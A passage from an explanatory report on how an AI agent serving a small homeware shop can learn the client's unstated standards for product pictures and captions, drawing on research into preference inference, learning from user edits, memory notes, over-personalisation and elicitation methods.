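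A shop's agent faces the same trade-off. A false rule about props could spoil all 40 of a month's pictures, while a missing rule may require a correction or two. The agent should apply only well-supported rules to work it delivers in bulk and keep the doubtful ones in the client record as open questions.

### Testing rules for pictures and captions

Code is easier to check than pictures. Anyone can run "sum" on an empty list and see what it returns, but a judge model has to decide whether a scene looks lived in, and its mistakes would produce false counterexamples. Software projects also tend to be documented in guides and change histories, whereas a shop may have only old emails. RepoNorm's order of work still applies to pictures, especially listing every relevant picture before judging any.

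To test a rule, the agent can hold back the latest month's pictures, both approved and rejected, and predict which ones the owner turned down. If the rule doesn't improve the predictions, the agent should not treat it as established. The rule may reflect a coincidence in the earlier pictures, or it may apply to too few of the later ones for a fair test.

For captions, *Aligning LLMs by Predicting Preferences from User Writing Samples* (Aroca-Ouellette, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) tested a method called PROSE that infers rules from writing samples. The agent writes its own version of a text the client has written, compares the two, revises its description of the client's style and tries again, up to five times. It then splits the description into separate rules and drops any that the client's other samples don't support.

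The clients were simulated, with GPT-4o writing emails and summaries to hidden preferences. A judge model scored how well the agent's texts showed those preferences, from −2 to 2. Averaged over four models, the scores were:

| What the agent had to work with | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the client | −1.00 |
| The description PROSE inferred | 1.07 |
| The client's samples | 1.37 |
| Both the description and the samples | 1.49 |
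| The true preferences | 1.83 |

Samples worked best for overall form, such as the style of a tweet, while descriptions worked best for tone, such as sharp criticism. In a small comparison, 16 people preferred texts written from both samples and descriptions to texts written from samples alone 69% of the time. An agent writing the shop's captions should therefore keep the approved captions alongside the rules it drew from them.

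Checking rules against other samples improved results by less than 2%. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues explain that the rules this check removed did little harm. Many, such as "be concise and direct", described what the model would have done anyway. Each simulated client also had one consistent set of preferences for each type of text. A real client's folder might contain stray drafts and work approved by two different people, so it would probably produce more harmful rules for the check to remove.

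### What the client could have chosen instead

An approved picture was at best the client's favourite among the options available, and the agent may be wrong about which options the client had. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, imagine a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in flashy packaging without noticing a cheaper pack that contains more. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will conclude that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

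Budgets can mislead an agent in the same way. The shop's older pictures might all have plain white backgrounds because the owner couldn't afford styled scenes. Suppose the agent starts with even odds on whether the owner prefers plain backgrounds or scenes, and expects an owner with a free choice to pick the preferred kind nine times out of ten. If it assumes the owner had a free choice, each plain picture multiplies the odds on plain backgrounds by nine, and three bring them to 729 to 1. But the owner would have used plain backgrounds with either preference, so the odds should stay even.

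Freedman and colleagues tested such mistakes about a person's options with simulated people and robots in small grid worlds. In the typical run, a wrong assumption about the options did not make the robot's behaviour any worse. The worst losses came when the robot wrongly believed the person could have chosen the best option and also overlooked options the person did have. An owner who would have loved styled scenes but could never afford them meets the first condition.

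Dates can help show why the older backgrounds were plain. If they changed as soon as the budget grew, money was the likely reason. The agent can also ask what limits applied to the old pictures. This matters more now that a generated scene costs little more than a generated white background, because the agent could easily keep following the old rule after the reason for it is gone. Even when money played no part, the agent should raise some patterns with the owner before making them rules, for example if every family in the approved scenes looks alike.

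### Reading what is missing from past work

The agent may also want to learn from what approved pictures never show. Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, start from the idea that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. In their main example, a robot has to cross a room with a vase in the middle, and nobody has told it to spare the vase. A woman called Alice has been walking around the same room, and the vase would probably be broken by now if she hadn't taken care. The method asks how likely each possible set of preferences makes the room's present state, and adds up all the ways in which Alice could have produced it:

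> P(room as it is now | preferences) = sum of P(past | preferences), over every past that ends in this room

With this method, a simulated robot learned to walk around the vase. It also learned to pick apples after seeing two in a basket.

Shah and colleagues call their assumptions unrealistic: the robot has an exact model of how its world works, the researchers chose by hand which features it considers, and one person with fixed aims shaped the room. A later paper, *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, aims to extend the idea to more complex tasks, using features that a model learns.

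An archive of approved work doesn't fully meet any of these assumptions. For an agent studying the archive, knowing how the world works would mean knowing how the pictures came about, including the trade's ordinary rates and the old budget. The shop's archive also reflects the tastes of the owner, the business partner and perhaps a photographer who left years ago, and those tastes may have changed over time.

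The simulated robot made mistakes that a shop's agent could repeat. In one room, the vase stood far from any route Alice would have taken, so the robot could infer nothing about her wishes from the vase being intact. It gave the vase no weight and broke it. Similarly, the shop's archive has no images of a blade pointing at the viewer, but only because the shop has never sold knives. When the first knives arrive, the agent has no evidence either way and shouldn't treat the lack of evidence as permission.

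In another test, the robot inferred that Alice slightly liked carpets because her likely routes happened to cross them. The mistake disappeared once the robot considered many possible starting points. Similarly, a linen napkin could appear in half the shop's pictures only because the photographer owned one.

The robot also struggled to separate things that occurred together. Alice had used up a battery to keep a toy train running, and the robot inferred that she wanted the train to run and also disliked batteries. If every left-lit picture in the archive also has the product left of centre, the agent can't tell from the pictures alone whether the owner cares about the lighting or the placement.

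### Leaving room for new ideas

An agent that follows approved work too closely will keep repeating last year's pictures when the client wants something new. Shah and colleagues had a similar problem because the preferences they inferred usually favoured leaving things as they were, which conflicts with any instruction to change something. They added the inferred preferences to the instructed goal, with an adjustable weight between them, and suggested that a robot might do better to ask.

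In *Creative Product Design under Brand Image Constraints* (2026), Onishi, Makino and colleagues measured the conflict directly. At a Toyota research laboratory, they had an AI system redesign 50 well-known products and brands, including cars, motorcycles, drinks, character series and carmakers' logos. The system first researched each product online and wrote a report on its market, its customers and what they value in it. It used the report and 20 random images to choose a creative direction. Then, over 15 rounds, one model criticised each design and another rewrote the prompt.

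To measure recognisability, a vision model from a different company looks at each finished image and names the brand or product. The score is the share it gets right. The same model rates novelty and usefulness from 1 to 5, and the creativity score is their harmonic mean:

> creativity = 2 × novelty × usefulness / (novelty + usefulness)

A design that scores 5 for novelty and 1 for usefulness gets only 1.7, while one that scores 3 for both gets 3.

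Rounds of criticism without the report or the creative direction produced the most creative designs, averaging 4.0 for creativity, but many were no longer recognisable. The full system's designs scored 3.5 and were recognisable much more often. Designs from a one-line prompt were as recognisable as the full system's but scored only 2.3 for creativity. When Onishi and colleagues tested the parts separately, adding the report made designs easier to recognise but less creative. For character series, designs made without a report drifted further from the original as the rounds went on. The full system's designs stayed recognisable, and eight of the ten series were correctly named at the end.

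No people judged the designs. Drinks and logos scored well under every method, probably because the name or lettering made the brand easy to recognize. The measure also depends on the vision model already being able to recognize the brand, as it would with Coca-Cola but not with a small homeware shop. The agent could adapt it by mixing a new picture with pictures from nine similar shops. A judge model would then see a few approved pictures and pick which of the ten belongs with them, with a 10% chance of guessing right.

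A picture could score high on that test and still be unacceptable. A near copy of last year's best picture would pass easily, and a picture of a pot with a lid that isn't sold with it might pass too. The agent would still need to check each picture for accuracy and measure how much it differs from earlier ones.

The differences among approved pictures show where the agent can safely try something new. If the owner has accepted oak, slate, linen and painted wood as backgrounds, tile is a small risk. If every background has been oak, the owner may insist on oak or may never have seen anything else, and the agent can find out only by showing the owner a different background.

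## Learning from corrections and keeping a record of the client

When the agent shows the owner a picture of a mug on tile instead of oak, the owner may edit it, comment on it, reject it or publish it without saying anything. The agent can learn more from some of these responses than from others.

### What each response reveals

An edit shows that something was wrong and what the owner prefers. If the owner crops a picture more tightly, the agent can measure the new crop. But the edit comes without an explanation, and it may be incomplete, since a busy owner may fix the crop and put up with a dull background.

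A comment points to a problem but usually doesn't say how to fix it. A rejection without a comment is harder to interpret, because any feature of the picture could have caused it, or the shop may have dropped the product. Silent acceptance is the weakest evidence, but it still helps the agent interpret the pictures that came back.

Take a picture of a breakfast set that the owner returns with the words "make it warmer". The owner may want yellower light, more signs of life on the table or a wall that is less grey. The agent might start by giving these explanations 50%, 30% and 20%. It then notices that the owner accepted five other pictures from the same delivery. All five have the same light, most have the same wall, and each has bread or a napkin on the table. The agent estimates that the owner would have accepted all five with a probability of 10% if the light were the problem, 80% if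 the props were, and 20% if the wall was:

> light: 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.05
>
> props: 0.30 × 0.80 = 0.24
>
> wall: 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.04
>
> belief that the owner wants more props: 0.24 / (0.05 + 0.24 + 0.04) = 73%

If the owner barely looked at the other five, the agent should be less sure, with the three probabilities closer together. Either way, it should add a cut loaf and keep the light and the wall the same. Changing all three might also please the owner, but the agent wouldn't learn which change mattered.

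### How CIPHER learns from edits

Gao, Taymanov and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning LLM Agents by Learning Latent Preference from User Edits*, turned this kind of learning into a measurable task. In their framework, PRELUDE, a person repeatedly asks an agent for a text and edits it before using it. The agent tries to keep the total amount of editing low:

> total edit cost = Δ(draft 1, edited text 1) + Δ(draft 2, edited text 2) + … + Δ(draft T, edited text T)

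Here T is the number of rounds, and Δ is the fewest tokens (words or parts of words) that someone would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the draft into the edited text. If the user leaves a draft alone, Δ is zero. There is no separate training period, so the agent's mistakes count even while it is learning.

Their method, CIPHER, keeps a history of past jobs, each with a short description of what the user seemed to want. The language model itself stays unchanged. Each round has these steps:

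1. CIPHER converts the new job's source text into a list of numbers and finds the most similar past jobs, either one or five of them.
2. If it has found several, a language model merges their descriptions into one.
3. The agent writes a draft to fit that description, and the user edits it.
4. If the edit cost is above a set threshold, the language model works out which preference would best explain the changes. CIPHER stores this new description with the job.
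5. If the cost is at or below the threshold, CIPHER stores the description it has just used.

When a user barely changes a draft, the description of the user's preferences was probably right. The last step is there because a language model asked to explain such small edits will instead infer that the user has no preference.

Gao and colleagues tested CIPHER on summaries of five kinds of document and on emails written from four kinds of notes. Each kind had its own hidden preferences, such as bullet points for Wikipedia pages and playful storytelling for news, and the agent wasn't told which kind it had been given. GPT-4 wrote the drafts and also played the user, who edited a draft only after judging that it wasn't good enough. Each run lasted 200 rounds. The table gives the total edit cost for the best version of each method, averaged over three runs.

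| Method | Summaries | Emails |
|---|---|---|
| No learning | 48,269 | 31,103 |
| One description, from the first five rounds | 65,218 | 24,562 |
| One description, updated every round | 57,915 | 26,852 |
| Similar past edits as examples | 38,560 | 30,949 |
| Similar past edits, with reasoning about the preference | 40,747 | 24,292 |
| CIPHER | 32,974 | 8,391 |
| Oracle, which gets the true preferences | 6,573 | 1,851 |

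CIPHER cut editing by almost a third for summaries and by 73% for emails. The two methods that used a single description of the user's preferences for every document did worse on summaries than an agent that learned nothing. Playful storytelling, for example, suits a news summary but doesn't suit notes on a Wikipedia page. An agent that records a client's rules but not where they apply could make similar mistakes.

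The oracle's summaries needed far less editing than CIPHER's. Gao and colleagues found that the most common cause of failure was a wrong explanation of an edit. For example, CIPHER often failed to infer that the user wanted a text to be brief. In a small test, three human volunteers edited summaries to match preferences they had been given. They left 60% of CIPHER's summaries unchanged, compared with 77% of the oracle's.

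### What later work on edits has improved

Edit cost turned out to be a noisy measure. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues, who developed PROSE, point out that two drafts written to the same preferences can need very different amounts of editing. A draft that meets only 65% of the user's preferences may also pass without an edit and so have an edit cost of zero. The draft also influences the edit, because people who revise a text stay close to it. Similarly, an owner who crops a picture may be adjusting a scene they would never have set up.

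In their own test, the agent and the simulated user therefore write separately. On a scale where 0 is an agent that knows nothing about the user and 100 is one with the user's true preferences, PROSE scored 33 points higher than CIPHER. A version of PROSE that worked just like CIPHER already led by about 21 points, so that part of the gain came from better prompts. Repeated revision and checking added the other 12. The 16 people who tried PROSE also compared it with CIPHER, and 92% of the time they preferred the texts based on both descriptions and samples.

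With enough edits, a developer can also train the model itself. Misra, Pacchiano and colleagues (2026), in *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits*, show that the same edit can serve as a text to imitate, as evidence that the new version is better than the old one, or as a cost to reduce. Imitation works badly when people fix only part of what is wrong. Under the paper's assumptions about users, an edit is sure to shrink the gap to the ideal by only a certain amount:

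> gap after the edit ≤ (1 − γ) × gap before the edit

The gap is the difference between the range of texts an agent might produce and the ideal range, and γ is the lowest probability that the user goes straight to the best version. At most a tenth of the gap remains if γ is 0.9, but as much as nine tenths may remain if γ is 0.1. A model that learns to copy the edited texts can end up with the same remaining gap, however many edits it is trained on.

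Misra and colleagues simulated thorough users, who enforced all their preferences in every edit, and partial users, who enforced only some of them each time. They then tested every model with a thorough user. For summaries, the edit cost as a share of the draft's length was:

| Training | On thorough edits | On partial edits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Imitate the edited text | 0.54 | 0.93 |
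| Prefer the edited text to the draft | 1.08 | 0.83 |
| Both together | 0.21 | 0.36 |

For emails and partial edits, training on both together did worse than preference training alone, scoring 0.49 compared with 0.34 (lower is better). The most dependable approach, by a small margin, was to keep several trained models and use the users' edits to choose among them.

This training used 10,000 to 20,000 edits, but a small shop will produce a few dozen in a year. The shop's agent can still apply the main lesson by treating a corrected picture as better than the draft but not necessarily perfect.

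### Corrections to pictures

Qian (2026), in *Where Does Personalization Reside in Photo Editing?*, examined 3,193 photographs that one professional had adjusted in the program Lightroom. A model learned the photographer's long-run habits and predicted settings for 11 new shoots. Its exposure was wrong by 0.59 stops on average, where one stop doubles or halves the light. Qian then gave it a few of the photographer's own edits from the same shoot. One of the formulas for using them was:

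> new setting = usual setting + k / (k + κ) × typical correction

Here k is the number of edited pictures, and the typical correction is the median difference between the photographer's settings and the model's usual ones. κ is high when corrections vary a lot within a shoot compared with how much they vary between shoots. With four edited pictures and a κ of 4, the model applies half the typical correction to the remaining pictures.

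Four edits reduced the error to about 0.47 stops, and 16 reduced it only to 0.45. In a separate comparison, the error was 0.47 stops with four pictures chosen at random and 0.67 with the first four of the shoot. The shop's agent could therefore ask the owner to correct four of the month's 40 pictures, picked at random, before it finishes the rest. The corrections would probably help more with brightness than with colour, since eight edits reduced the exposure error by 21% and the saturation error by less than 2%.

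But matching someone's past settings doesn't guarantee that they will like the result. Qian showed the photographer three versions of each of 50 pictures without saying which method had produced them. The photographer preferred the version with the most accurate exposure only 18% of the time, compared with the 33% expected by chance. The previews were simplified and only one person judged them, so the result is a reason for caution but doesn't establish a general pattern.

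*PerTouch* (2025) describes a retouching agent that stores the type of scene and the settings the user finally accepts for it. When a later request is as vague as "Optimize this image", the agent looks up what the user accepted for similar scenes. A shop's agent could use the same method to keep separate settings for breakfast tables and plain catalogue pictures.

### Notes that carry over between jobs

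In *MULTISESSIONCOLLAB*, Mehri, Kargupta and colleagues (2026) tested whether an agent's notes about a person improve its later work. They simulated 100 users who needed help with problems from five collections covering mathematics, logic, medicine and general knowledge. Each user had three preferences about how the agent should work, such as giving one step at a time or ending with a summary. If the agent violated a preference, the user complained and wouldn't use the answer until the agent complied. Each user went through 20 sessions per collection, for a total of 10,000 sessions per agent.

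After a session, the agent rereads the conversation and updates its notes on what the user wants, when that applies and how to provide it. It starts the next session with those notes, and before each reply a language model picks the relevant ones.

Mehri and colleagues also trained two small models to write better notes, using this reward:

> reward = coverage of the user's preferences + correct format

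A judge model reads the messages in which the user complained and scores the notes from 0 to 3 for coverage. Notes get full marks only if they include every preference, give practical guidance and contain nothing invented. The model being trained writes eight sets of notes for each conversation, and training makes it more likely to write notes like those that score above the group's average. The reward depends on how complete the notes are, so it doesn't directly measure whether they help in the next session.

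The table gives the share of problems solved and, in brackets, the number of complaints per session.

| Model | No notes | With notes | With notes, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 36.2% (2.67) | 35.2% (2.62) | 39.6% (2.01) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 34.0% (2.63) | 35.5% (2.11) | 36.8% (1.85) |
| gpt-oss-20b | 42.4% (3.00) | 45.5% (2.65) | not trained |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.8% (2.98) | 46.4% (1.96) | not trained |

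Qwen did slightly worse with its own untrained notes than with none, so the quality of the notes matters, and so does their length. After 20 sessions, the notes averaged 216 tokens, while the full conversations ran to almost 22,000. On medical questions, Llama 3.3's success rate was 46% with neither, 44% with the full conversations, and 50% with the notes.

Notes the agent wrote on the job worked about as well as a list of the user's true preferences. Averaged over the five collections, Llama 3.3 solved 46% of problems with either, though users complained less often when it had the list (1.6 times per session) than when it had the notes (2.0). Mehri and colleagues think the notes made up for missing preferences by including when a preference applied and how to satisfy it.

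They then had 19 people, mostly students and software engineers, work with agents in series of three sessions. Some series involved only coding, and others mixed writing, mathematics and coding. By the third session, the median conversation in the coding series took 6 turns with notes and 10 without. In the mixed series, it took 4 turns with notes and 8 without. Participants found the agents with notes more personal, but less so when the type of work changed from session to session. They also said that a preference the agent had learned earlier worked less well than one they repeated during the session.

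The participants were following preferences the researchers had given them, and the simulated users complained openly about every violation. None of the simulated users changed their minds or wanted different things in different situations, whereas the homeware shop's owner and partner do both.

### A client record for the homeware shop

A usable client record has to show where each rule applies and why the agent believes it. Every entry therefore needs a rule, a scope, the evidence, a level of confidence, a date and the name of whoever said it. After a year of work, three of the shop's entries might look like this:

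| | Light | Jokes | Lived-in scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | Light comes from the left | No jokes | No more than two things in use, nothing dirty |
| Scope | All product pictures | Captions in the trade catalogue | Table and kitchen scenes |
| Evidence | Owner rejected 15 of 24 pictures with light from the right, but only one in ten of the others | Partner struck out all seven jokes in the catalogue; owner kept jokes on Instagram | 31 approved scenes; six rejected ones with stains or too many crumbs |
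| Confidence | High | High | Medium |
| Last checked | 2 March | 20 March | 25 March |
| Who said it | Nobody; the agent inferred it | The business partner | Owner asked for "lived in"; the agent inferred the limits |

The evidence for each entry should link to the pictures and captions themselves, so that the owner can check the entry and the agent can look at them again if a rule stops working. Recording who said what also prevents the agent from presenting its own guess as an instruction the owner gave.

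In April, the breakfast set comes back with "make it warmer". The agent adds a cut loaf, keeps the light and the wall as they were, and the owner accepts the new version. The old rule set an upper limit on things in use but allowed an empty table. The agent changes the third entry to:

> Rule: one or two things in use, nothing dirty
>
> Scope: table and kitchen scenes
>
> Evidence: as before, plus the breakfast set, which the owner returned with an empty table and accepted with a cut loaf under the same light
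>
> Confidence: medium for the upper limit, low for the lower limit
>
> Last checked: 18 April
>
> Who said it: the owner, in a comment that the agent had to interpret

The agent should not add a rule that the owner likes warm light, because nothing in this exchange supports one. It should also keep the old version of the entry, so that it can undo just this change if the owner sends back the next two scenes with a loaf as cluttered.

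### When an entry is wrong or out of date

Some requests apply only once. If the owner wants red napkins for Christmas and the agent stores "use red napkins", it will use them again in July. A system can easily learn the circumstances of old jobs. In Qian's study of photographs, one model learned to predict how the photographer departed from the usual settings. On shoots it knew, its exposure error was 0.17 stops, compared with 0.20 for a model that predicted the settings directly. On new shoots the advantage disappeared, with errors of 0.59 and 0.58. Qian thinks the model had memorised corrections that suited particular shoots.

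The agent should therefore apply a new request only to the current job unless the owner says otherwise. If the same request comes up again in a different kind of job, the agent can apply it more widely. Three comments about one Christmas delivery count as one piece of evidence.

Tastes also change, so the evidence needs dates. The agent could halve the weight of each observation every six months. Twenty approvals of linen napkins from a year ago would then count as five, and a few recent rejections could outweigh them. Six months is a starting guess, and the agent can try other periods to see which best predicts the owner's latest decisions. Rules about accuracy, such as the one about lids, should keep their full weight.

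When two approvers disagree, the agent shouldn't blend their wishes into one rule. In round 19 of one run, CIPHER's merged description for Wikipedia pages correctly specified bullet points but also a "Narrative Q&A Style", although the simulated user wanted questions and answers only for film reviews. Separate entries, like the one for jokes in the trade catalogue, avoid this mixing. If both people approve the same channel, the agent needs to ask which of them has the final say.

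### Preferences in the wrong place

An agent can remember a preference correctly and still use it where it doesn't belong. Hu, Long and colleagues (2026), in *OP-Bench*, call this over-personalisation and measured it with 1,700 test questions based on long conversations. Some questions had nothing to do with what the agent remembered about the user. Others tempted it to agree with the user's mistakes, or checked whether it gave much the same answer to different questions. For variety, the score is:

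> variety = 1 − average similarity between the answers

Adding memory lowered the overall score by between 26% and 61%, depending on the model and the memory system. The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini, and higher scores are better. The last column comes from a separate test of how well the agent recalls past conversations.

| Memory system | Unrelated questions | Variety | Overall | Recall |
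|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.9 | 71.9 | 83.1 | not given |
| Simple search of past conversations | 77.6 | 63.3 | 56.0 | 48.7 |
| Mem0 | 48.2 | 56.0 | 46.3 | 6.1 |
| MemU | 38.0 | 54.0 | 40.5 | 56.8 |
| MEMOS | 42.7 | 54.7 | 41.9 | 77.9 |

MEMOS was the best at recall but among the worst at leaving memories out of answers where they didn't belong. A developer who tested only recall would have chosen it over the simple search, which made this mistake less often.

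Hu and colleagues found two causes of over-personalisation. The memory systems returned memories even when none were relevant, and the models then gave those memories more than twice as much attention as the question, after allowing for length. Having a model check or condense the memories first helped only partly. The methods that improved the over-personalisation score most, by up to 20%, often reduced recall, by up to 8.5%. Methods that left recall intact improved the score by at most 6.7%. The questions were synthetic and the models are no longer the strongest, so the exact figures may not hold for current agents. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (2026) treats over-personalisation as a problem of judgment and holds that an agent should use a memory only when it helps to work out what the person wants now.

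Image-editing systems can apply a client's preferences where they don't belong. *Personalized Image Editing in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collaborative Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) describes a system that fits its edits to a user's earlier likes and dislikes. For a user who likes unicorns and rainbows, it adds them to helmets, guitars and watchtowers. That may please a child, but a shop that likes linen napkins doesn't want one in a picture of a garden spade.

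Similarity alone is a poor guide to when a preference applies. In some of Hu and colleagues' trick questions, the memories closely resembled the question but didn't belong in the answer. The shop's agent can instead use the scope of each entry, checking the product, channel and approver before it reads the rule. When writing a caption for the trade catalogue, it would then skip the entry that allows jokes on Instagram. Hu and colleagues didn't test such a filter, and it will work only if the agent has recorded the scopes correctly.

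If the variety score shows that the 40 pictures for April are much more alike than the approved pictures from earlier months were, the agent is probably applying its rules too rigidly.

Dated evidence also helps when the owner misremembers. In Hu and colleagues' test, GPT-4o-mini's score for resisting false claims about the past fell from 68 to between 22 and 27 when the model was given memory. If the owner writes that the teapots "always" had a plain background, the agent can check last year's pictures before agreeing. The owner can still choose a plain background now.

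### Keeping one client's standards out of another's work

The agent may also work for a rival homeware shop, and could then give away the client's standards without copying any pictures, for instance by using the client's unreleased look for children's tableware in the rival's catalogue. *PersonaEdit* (2026), which studies adapting models to individual users by changing the models themselves, mentions privacy leaks among the risks. It also warns that edits may be hard to undo and may interfere with each other as they build up. Its experiments treated each user separately and didn't measure leaks.

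Searching a shared store for similar past jobs would be especially risky, because the jobs most like the rival's are the first shop's. Each client therefore needs a separate store, and the agent should be able to open only the current client's. It should also start a new session when it changes clients, and nobody should train a shared model on one client's corrections. CIPHER shows that an agent can learn from edits without such training. Gao and colleagues chose this design because training a model for every user is expensive and may undo the original model's safety testing.

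Some of what the agent learns is ordinary skill, which human photographers also take from one client to the next. The agent can reasonably reuse anything it could have learned from published pictures, but the owner's rejected drafts, the partner's dislikes and the plans for new products should stay in the shop's record.

The operator can test whether clients' records stay separate by adding a made-up client with an odd rule, such as a blue thread around every spoon. If no blue thread appears in 300 pictures for other clients, such a rule probably leaks into fewer than 1% of pictures (roughly 3 / 300, at 95% confidence). This test would catch a whole rule carried over into other clients' pictures, but it could miss a gradual drift towards another client's lighting or colours.

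Clients should also decide whether the agent may learn from their corrections. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues call for explicit consent, and Gao and colleagues add that users should be able to withdraw it at any time. If the homeware shop leaves, the operator can quickly delete its record, but removing its corrections from a model trained on them would be much harder.

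## Questions and samples that draw out a standard

An agent with a new client has no corrections to learn from, and even a full client record has gaps when the shop tries something new. In either case, the agent must use elicitation, drawing out what the owner wants through questions, choices or samples. The best method depends on why the owner left the standard out of the brief.

| Why the brief leaves it out | What to try | In the homeware shop |
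|---|---|---|
| The owner could say it, and the agent can guess the possible answers | Fixed choices | "Which channels can have jokes: Instagram, the website, the catalogue?" |
| The owner could say it, but the agent can't guess what it is | An open question | "Why did you last send a picture back to a supplier?" |
| It seems too obvious to mention | A deliberately wrong sample | A rough picture of a pot with a lid it doesn't ship with |
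| The owner has never noticed it | A request for past examples | Ten pictures the owner used and ten the owner turned down |
| The owner can judge it but can't describe it | Paired samples | One breakfast table with two things in use, and the same table with four |
| The owner describes it one way and applies it another | Watching the owner choose | The owner picks a home-page picture from 20 while sharing a screen |
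| The owner hasn't decided yet | Paired samples, with "neither" and "not yet" as answers | Two looks for one children's plate |

Open questions work better when they ask about a particular event, because the owner can remember a picture they sent back more easily than a general rule. Multiple-choice questions are quicker to answer, but they need a "something else" option in case the agent has guessed wrong.

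Paired samples should differ in only one respect, like the two versions of the breakfast set. The agent should also vary which picture goes on the right, since the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking study favoured that side without knowing it. A few well-chosen samples can be enough to find the owner's limit. Suppose the owner will accept a lived-in scene with up to some number of things in use, and that number is between zero and seven. The agent shows a scene with four, which the owner rejects, then one with two, which the owner accepts, and then one with three, which the owner rejects. The agent now knows the limit is two, after showing three samples to decide among eight possibilities. In practice the limit will be less sharp, because a teaspoon clutters a table less than a cereal box, so the agent should try a few more scenes close to it.

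There is little evidence that deliberately wrong samples help draw out a standard. The best example so far, from Ferrari and colleagues' interviews, was accidental. The analyst guessed wrong about the art historian's photographs. An agent that makes mistakes on purpose should label them as tests. Otherwise the owner may think the agent is careless, or publish the wrong picture.

### Mood boards, laddering, grids and observation

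Designers and researchers have worked out fuller procedures, and an agent can adapt four of them.

A mood board is a collection of pictures, colours and materials that conveys the intended atmosphere of a piece of work. The agent could gather 20 varied pictures of kitchens and tables and ask the owner to sort them quickly into "yes" and "no". It then asks which part of each chosen picture the owner likes, because they may love the morning light but dislike the crockery. The agent crops or labels the pictures to show those parts and sends the board back for the owner to confirm.

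In laddering, the agent starts from a concrete preference and repeatedly asks why it matters. Suppose the owner prefers the picture with crumbs on the breadboard. When the agent asks why, the owner says the table looks in use. When the agent asks why that matters, the owner says customers think handmade bowls are too precious for every day. The agent can then go back down the ladder by asking what else would make a bowl look ordinary enough to use, and the owner might suggest cereal. Knowing the underlying purpose also helps with products that crumbs wouldn't suit, such as vases. But asking for reasons can distort a choice, so the agent should get the owner's choice before asking why, then test the reason on a new picture.

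The repertory grid comes from the psychologist George Kelly, who developed it in the 1950s to find the distinctions a person uses to make sense of the world. The agent shows three pictures and asks in what way two of them are alike and different from the third. The owner might say that two look "as if someone just left the room" and the third looks "like a shop window". Those phrases become the two ends of a scale. After several more sets of three have produced more scales, the owner rates every picture on each of them, and also rates whether the shop would use it:

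| Scale, from 1 to 5 | Mug | Bowls | Jug | Breakfast set | Vase | Saucepan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would use it – would not | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Someone just left – shop window | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
| Warm – cool | 4 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 1 |

The agent adds up the differences between each row and the first. The "someone just left" row differs by 3 points in total and the "warm" row by 13, or 11 with its ends swapped. In this invented grid, "someone just left" predicts the owner's decisions much better than "warm" does, even though the owner may call every good picture warm. Six pictures are too few to confirm this, so the agent should check the "someone just left" scale against the next delivery.

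Contextual inquiry, which Hugh Beyer and Karen Holtzblatt developed for software design, means watching people do their real work and asking about it as they go. The observer acts like an apprentice and offers interpretations for the other person to correct. Suppose the owner shares a screen while updating the website, shrinks each picture to the size of a stamp and removes two. The agent asks whether the owner is checking how the pictures look on a phone. The owner says no, the aim is to check that each product stands out on a page of 30. The owner might never have mentioned this check in an interview, just as DNV's surveyors left things out of theirs.

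### The Aalborg study of designers and mock clients

Paludan, Fredsgård and colleagues (2025), in *If we misunderstand the client, we misspend 100 hours*, tested whether software could do some of this work before a client and designer first meet. They began at Aalborg University in Denmark by interviewing 11 designers from 10 companies. The designers had 10 to 30 years of experience in industrial design, graphic design or architecture.

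One graphic designer described clients who say "We make steel, just make something cool" but turn out to have limits on what they will accept. The designers find those limits by talking with clients, and use briefs and mood boards to check their understanding. One designer makes mood boards with AI-generated pictures, though clients sometimes "struggle to abstract from what they see". Several designers liked the idea of an AI system that prepares clients for a meeting, but none wanted it to replace the meeting.

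The researchers then built four versions of a questionnaire about a company's visual identity, each with the same 17 questions. Two were ordinary forms, and in the other two GPT-4o-mini asked the questions in a chat. One form and one chat accepted only free text. The other form and chat offered multiple-choice answers, pairs of opposite adjectives, sets of pictures and colour palettes as well as free text. In the chat with choices, the model tailored the options to what the person had already said.

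Fifty mock clients each used one version, with between 11 and 15 people per version. One researcher, who didn't know which version an answer came from, rated the answers from 0 to 2 for clarity, relevance and detail. Only clarity differed significantly:

| Comparison | Gain in clarity |
|---|---|
| AI rather than no AI, with free text | 0.21 |
| AI rather than no AI, with choices | 0.50 |
| Choices rather than free text, with AI | 0.36 |
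| Choices rather than free text, without AI | 0.06 (worked out from the other three) |

Paludan and colleagues conclude that both features made answers clearer, but choices helped noticeably only when AI was present. To get a full score for clarity, an answer had to use complete sentences without significant grammatical problems. The model had written the options in the version where choices helped, so part of the gain may come from the model's prose. The ratings also left out answers people gave by picking pictures, colours or adjectives, so we can't tell from them how well a digital mood board works.

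Both features made the questionnaire feel less dependable, meaning less predictable and less under the user's control. On a scale from −3 to 3, AI lowered the dependability score by 0.64 and choices lowered it by 0.50. AI also lowered the efficiency score by 0.63. People felt about equally well prepared for a meeting whichever version they used.

Some of these losses probably come from the prototype. People complained that the chat was slow and repetitive and that they couldn't go back to change an answer. The model asked a follow-up question whenever a free-text answer was shorter than 60 characters, usually just a request to elaborate. It could also ask about the target age group after the person had already given it. Paludan and colleagues recommend an ordinary form with an AI assistant inside it, where people can always write freely and revise their answers.

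Mock clients can't show whether clearer answers lead to better work, because no designer made anything from their answers for them to judge. They were preparing for an imaginary meeting on behalf of their workplace, an association or an invented project. None was looking for a new visual identity, so they had no money at stake. Someone who has just made up a business also has no tacit standards for its pictures, unlike the homeware shop's owner, who has been choosing pictures for years.

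The researchers then took the system back to seven of the ten companies. The designers liked it for new clients, but one said that sending it to an existing client "might actually scare them away". They wanted it to ask about needs and leave the solutions to the designers. One wanted to read the client's raw answers before seeing the AI's interpretation, and another would trust the interpretation once the client had approved it. Some mock clients had already found that the AI's interpretations of their answers included things that didn't apply.

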